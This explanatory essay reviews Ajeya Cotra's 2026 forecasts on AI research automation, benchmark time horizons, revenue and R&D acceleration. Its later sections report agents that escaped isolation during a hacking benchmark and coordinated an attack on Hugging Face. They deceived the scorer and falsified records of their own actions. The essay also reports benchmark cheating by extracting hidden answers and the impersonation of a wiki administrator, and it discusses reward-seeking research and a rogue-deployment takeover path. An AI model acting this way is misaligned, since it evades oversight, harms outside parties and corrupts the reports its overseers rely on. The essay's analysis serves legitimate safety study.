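In January, Cotra defined near-full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She admitted that the 25% figure was arbitrary, and in April *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) replaced it with three thresholds.

AI reaches *adequacy* in a field when it can make any progress at all without people. Farming has never come close, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody worked. AI reaches *parity* when losing it would slow the field more than losing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when the field would do better without people. This is already true of chess, where anyone who wants to win the most games per dollar should leave the human out.

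The table applies these definitions to an imaginary company that makes 100 units of research progress a month when people and AIs work together. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Progress with people only | Progress with AIs only |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 70 | 0 |
| Adequacy | 60 | 1 |
| Parity | 29 | 30 |
| Cotra's January definition | 20 | 76 |
| Supremacy | 10 | 101 |

The two columns don't have to add up to 100, because people and AIs make each other more productive. At parity, this company would still lose 70% of its progress by firing its staff, so it would keep them, and outsiders would see nothing unusual. Cotra made a similar point about adequacy, that nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely do it. Her thresholds, though clearer than "AGI", are therefore hard to observe. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue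 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR's November estimate that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. That estimate would put the middle column at 50 but leave the last one unknown.

Cotra applied each threshold to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. In April she thought adequacy in AI research was very close and might already have been reached, and that parity could follow a couple of years later. She expected supremacy within another year after parity, since the world would then have the equivalent of millions of AI researchers instead of thousands.

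According to the same Planned Obsolescence post, the resulting AIs would learn physical skills from far less data, so reaching the production milestones would mainly require building enough robots and putting the AIs to work. Production adequacy is close to the self-sufficiency described in the January post. By the time AIs reached production supremacy, people would be worse than useless at any physical task with a measurable outcome. Every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. Most of Lee's objections concern the step from research to production, which the post covers in a few sentences.

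### The forecasts for 2026

On 14 January, Planned Obsolescence published Cotra's predictions for the year, after a review of her predictions for 2025. She had entered the 2025 predictions in a survey in December 2024 and came third of 421 forecasters, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* She had still overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered the survey.

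Her worst error was on the combined annualized revenue (December revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. She expected it to rise from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total for that December at about $6.4 billion. Starting from that figure and assuming the same growth rate, Cotra would have predicted about $24 billion.

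| Measure | Start of 2026 | Cotra's median for the end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | About a work week |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | At least 166 |
| Annualized revenue of the three companies | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | About $131 billion without xAI |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Two newer models have since taken the top places. This forecast looks close.

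Cotra's revenue forecast of $110 billion again looks too low, though the result is well within her range of $60 billion to $300 billion. Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of $81 billion in a November filing, which also warned that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of that month, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that Anthropic's method would have raised OpenAI's figure to about $70 billion. Cotra also seems to have made a slip in calling her forecast a roughly fivefold increase,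 since $110 billion is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion, which may prove closer to the result.

Cotra gave much lower odds to four extreme outcomes by the end of the year:

- near-full automation of AI research: 10%
- an AI better than the world's leading expert in every field, at similar cost: 5%
- self-sufficient AI: 2.5%
- an AI population that not even the US military could destroy or bring back under control: 0.5%

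She thought an AI that outdid every expert would come about mainly if AI research was automated and an intelligence explosion followed within months. Her numbers therefore imply that if AI research were automated during 2026, there would be roughly an even chance of such an AI by the end of the year. But she thought that most likely "nothing too crazy" would happen.

### From 24 hours to more than 100

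Cotra revised her time-horizon forecast after seven weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) reported that METR, where she now worked, had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. But of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. With ten months of progress still to come, Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

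Her January forecast had relied mostly on the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. That trend would have taken it to just under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because there were signs of a faster recent trend. Doubling every four months would have given about 39 hours.

She also wondered whether the measure would remain meaningful. Several people can divide up a month-long software project fairly well, but not an hour of debugging. If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, AIs that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of any length, with some of them assigning work to others. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A colleague had suggested instead measuring how long a large team would need, so that a 1,000-hour project that a team could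 finish in 60 hours would count as a 60-hour task.

Cheating soon made the measurements even harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

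In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 40 hours to 100 takes nearly five months, so Cotra's March guess may prove too high.

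The trend is more certain than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times were systematically wrong, so the true value for a 40-hour result could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

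It is also unclear how much the tests reveal about ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside the companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the companies' data. In its update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Research involves many judgments like those needed to design a useful evaluation, so a long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that AI could replace a company's researchers.

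### The ten tasks

The January post also listed ten concrete tasks. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of the five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. She scored all ten as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In the last column, "open" means that she had not counted the task as done, but the forecast runs until 31 December.

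| Task | January odds | Cotra's verdict in August | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done | Done |
| Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player | 20% | Not done | Open |
| Organize a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear | Open |
| Organize a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done | Open |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | On track | Open |
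| Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not done, but possible this year | Open |
| Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | 80% | Probably done | Probably done |
| Make a long text game or visual novel to match admired ones | 20% | Not done | Open |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done | Done |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue | 20% | Done "in spirit" | Done |

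Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Cotra thought it had learned the game more efficiently than a child would, because a child's brain does far more computation. She put the brain at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and the model at perhaps 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> per token (piece of text) it processes. On those figures, Fable would have to process 450 million tokens to match the computation a child's brain does in 50 hours. The comparison leaves out the enormous computation used to train the model.

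Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. It was less clear at the time whether AI could write the research paper. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but people on X doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough to write the paper themselves. This doubt matters much less given later results, which a leading journal would be very unlikely to reject for clumsy prose. In September AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous in mathematics, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important problems, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

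Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of successes so far is close to what her odds implied. AI has completed one of the five tasks she gave 20% odds, which is the expected number, and three of the five easier ones, one short of the expected four. She noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favor AI. She had delegated much of the scoring to Fable and OpenAI's Sol, though she overruled Fable when it scored the birthday party and the video too generously. She did not think the results should automatically raise her odds for the extreme outcomes.

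### How other forecasters did

Most forecasters made larger errors in the same direction. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, compared 18 months of AI progress with predictions from several groups. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

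Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two companies passed $100 billion during the summer and stood at $105 billion in August. Cotra's forecast of $110 billion for three companies was a little better, while Todd's forecast of $225 billion now looks too high. The scenario *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. However, the scenario overestimated the overall speed of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) calculates that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted speed, and Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90%.

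AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium problem was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Cotra's 20% forecast for a publishable paper in 2026 looks good by comparison, but a publishable paper is a much easier achievement.

Todd attributes many of his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent acceleration would last. He often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. The same explanation fits Cotra's time-horizon forecast. The misses are not independent, because the same acceleration raised scores in both coding and mathematics and probably helped revenue too. A long list of forecasts that were too low is therefore weaker evidence of a general bias than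 it appears. Cotra's benchmark forecasts a year earlier had mostly been too high, which also counts against a general bias toward low forecasts.

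## August to November 2026: two warnings and the evidence behind them

About two weeks after scoring her ten tasks, Cotra published a much more alarming post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a long series of actions on a computer with little supervision.) Cotra had investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices with her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

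### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way around the isolation. Roughly 1,200 ended up on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack.

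Cotra had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks. In fact, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the answers within hours. But they believed the scorer would also check how each agent had got its answer, so they started several large projects to mislead it. Most of the attackers were looking for information about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

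She was also surprised by how much the agents helped each other. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that the others could learn from, and agents often pressed each other to do this. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained a disguised action. The disguised actions they found were small tests, but Cotra could not rule out better disguises that nobody had noticed.

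The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also limited what they could look at. The review concentrated on the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026) and left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

### Does this confirm the training-game argument?

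Cotra argued in 2023 that a model that understands its graders may do whatever earns a high score, whether or not its developers want it to. Much of what happened in July fits that argument. The agents reasoned at length about what the scorer would check and tried to make cheating look like honest work. Some recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway.

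Other details fit Cotra's 2022 scenario less well. In it, the model Alex behaves well as long as people are in control, because they could retrain it. The July agents tried to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Their situational awareness was patchy, since they spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have risked that score for the other agents. The incident also shows little about how common such behavior is. The 1,200 agents were probably no more than 6% of those OpenAI launched, and the cheating usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible.

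One incident also cannot answer Alex Turner's objection that reward may strengthen habits without making a model want reward. This is hard to test by watching a model in ordinary training, because the grader and the developers usually want nearly the same thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) separates the two. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

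This is hard to explain if training only gave o3 fixed habits, such as mentioning goblins, because those habits would not change when the model learned something new about its grader. The result therefore supports Cotra's side of the dispute, but it comes from a single run, and safety training might remove some of the tendency before a model reaches the public.

In December, van der Weij and colleagues (2026) published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An invented example shows why this is plausible. If a company gives a model 10,000 attempts at one task, a trick that works only on that task has 10,000 chances to earn reward. If the company spreads the attempts over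 1,000 tasks, each such trick has only ten chances, while working out what the grader rewards still has 10,000. Cotra assumed this kind of varied training in her 2022 scenario. The framework gives a reason to expect reward-seeking from it, but researchers still have to measure the size of the effect in experiments.

### More than halfway to a takeover?

Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. Compared with that, Cotra wrote, the July attack felt like "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Two days later, in response to questions, she explained that she thought leading agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. This meant they would keep running secretly inside an AI company. The six-month estimate applied only to this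 first step. The agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. They might gain control of the company as it handed more of its work to AI, and they could seize power by force if governments and militaries also depended on these systems by then.

The 50% figure is an impression, since nobody knows how hard the remaining steps are. The attack died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, whereas a rogue deployment would have to keep itself going and stay hidden from people looking for it. But the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems sounds like a move in that direction. That compromise might be the best evidence for or against Cotra's claim, but it was outside the scope of her investigation.

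In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, an article for the technology site Techdirt, Moody (2026) objected to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures important issues. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport likewise called the explanation for the "swarms" relatively mundane. But Moody took the behavior itself seriously, and admitted that the agents' sacrifices were hard to describe without anthropomorphism. Moody's article also covers two similar incidents. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to work together on tasks, and impersonated its administrator. In the other, an agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code.

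Cotra's prediction depends on what the agents are trying to achieve, though it does not require them to resent anyone. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that they were just trying very hard to complete their tasks and hid information because it helped. If so, an agent would have reason to maintain a secret operation only until its task ended, which could be a long time if a company had given it a very long task. The next step Cotra predicts is more likely if the agents also have aims that outlast their tasks. The best evidence for such aims is her observation that agents often tried to make the group more capable even when this did not help with their own tasks.

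Epoch AI thought the agents' hacking ability was foreseeable. This is compatible with Cotra's surprise, which was mostly about how the agents used their abilities. But if the ability was foreseeable, OpenAI could have prepared for it. Another forum commenter asked why the company had not run the tests on machines with no outside connection. To the extent that weak precautions caused the attack, companies have more room to prevent the next one, and the attack shows less about how close a takeover is.

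The post drew more attention than usual for the blog. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the post and another new account of the attack had renewed discussion about whether lawmakers should help slow AI development. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Cotra about the incident for more than two hours.

### A doubling of the pace at Anthropic

Ten weeks later, in a post of 6 November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra wrote that a new METR report was a much bigger update about AI risk than the Hugging Face attack (Cotra, 2026). She had not worked on the report and had seen only the public version.

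METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

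The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explained in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised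 them.

A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

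The public numbers leave some doubt about both conditions. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, as Brinsa noted, so the ratio to its *fastest* earlier rate may be below 1.9. METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

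### From a doubling to a tenfold speedup

Cotra used the report to estimate how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves. She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the compute multipliers that researchers have found. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add:

growth in capability = growth in compute multipliers + growth in training compute

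Suppose training compute and the multipliers each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while training compute still contributes one, the multipliers must contribute three, growing three times as fast as before. If they had contributed two thirds of the growth, they would have to grow 2.5 times as fast. In general, if the multipliers contributed a share *s* of the growth and overall progress becomes *a* times as fast, their growth must rise by a factor of 1 + (*a* − 1)/*s*. Cotra's range for a doubling is about 2.5 to 3, which she widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

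Researchers find multipliers by having ideas and testing them, so they need both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two are about equally important and used the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula from economics, to make the rate of discovery proportional to √(labor × experiments). If experiments stay on their old path, increasing the multipliers by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labor.

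The last step allows for diminishing returns. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Before AI helped much, Anthropic could make up for this by adding staff and chips. Its human workforce still grows at roughly the old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labor to keep progress at the new speed. Cotra thought the necessary speedup might be about tenfold after several months, though she called the figure very uncertain. She meant that each researcher would get ten days of work done per day, which is more useful than having a team of ten, because teammates have to coordinate.

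The table shows how much the result depends on each assumption. The first row assumes that overall progress has doubled, that multipliers previously supplied half of it, and that labor and experiments matter equally. Each other row changes one assumption. No row includes diminishing returns.

| Assumption | Speedup in multipliers | Speedup in labor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 9 |
| Multipliers supplied two thirds of past growth | 2.5 | 6.3 |
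| Overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Labor has two thirds of the weight | 3 | 5.2 |
| Labor has one third of the weight | 3 | 27 |
| Experiments get twice the expected computing power | 3 | 4.5 |

The weight on labor matters most, and Cotra chose equal weights for simplicity. The 1.4 in the third row is METR's own estimate with all developers included, and using it cuts the answer by almost two thirds.

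Cotra pointed out that her result was close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji. METR treated that number as very loose evidence. But in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speedup very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, but Kwa concluded that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. This is a lower bound, so it does not conflict with Cotra's figure. If Redwood Research and Cotra were both right, the speedup rose from less than fourfold to about tenfold in roughly half a year. Better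 internal models could explain some of that, but such a large jump is also a reason to suspect that tenfold is too high.

### How long the acceleration could last

In 2023, Cotra had argued that AI would speed up AI research long before it could do all of it. She now added that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The result depends heavily on the rate of compounding. If progress stays at twice its old speed, the next 12 months will bring two years of progress at the old rate. If the speed instead doubled after every four months, they would bring nearly five. A single observed doubling is not enough to tell which is closer to the truth, and nobody knows how many years of progress at the old rate superintelligence requires.

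O'Shei (2026) objected in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that researchers who can set up a test in hours still have to wait for chips, power and clean data. Cotra's estimate already accounts for some of this, since labor has to rise ninefold to triple the rate of discovery because experiments are limited. But her formula implies that enough labor can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If that stops being true, the acceleration will level off however fast the researchers become. One Anthropic researcher's account suggests that staff there had not yet reached this limit. They used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they were trying far more of them.

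In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the acceleration. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

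Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the situation grim but the report unsurprising, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for some time. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Mowshowitz was more surprised that METR's own staff had expected so little. Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with her modeling, had predicted that progress this year would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. Under the assumptions in the table's first row, that would require a labor speedup of only 1.7 to 2.6. Mowshowitz also wanted Congress to see the full report and supported Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

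Many others changed their forecasts. The most striking example in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is Paul Christiano, who thought AI might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026), a short primer, also brought Cotra's estimate to newcomers. The primer attributes almost all of the acceleration to AI, which is more definite than METR's guess of 80%.

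In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published four days after Cotra's post, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a different view of what to expect. They agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's number measures progress on well-specified tasks, but researchers also have to decide which questions are worth pursuing, so this gap is a problem for any extrapolation from that number.

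They also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. This is a strong objection to the end of Cotra's August scenario, in which governments and militaries quickly come to depend on AI. It is a weaker objection to the beginning, because AI companies are already reorganizing their research around AI and don't have to wait for other institutions to change.
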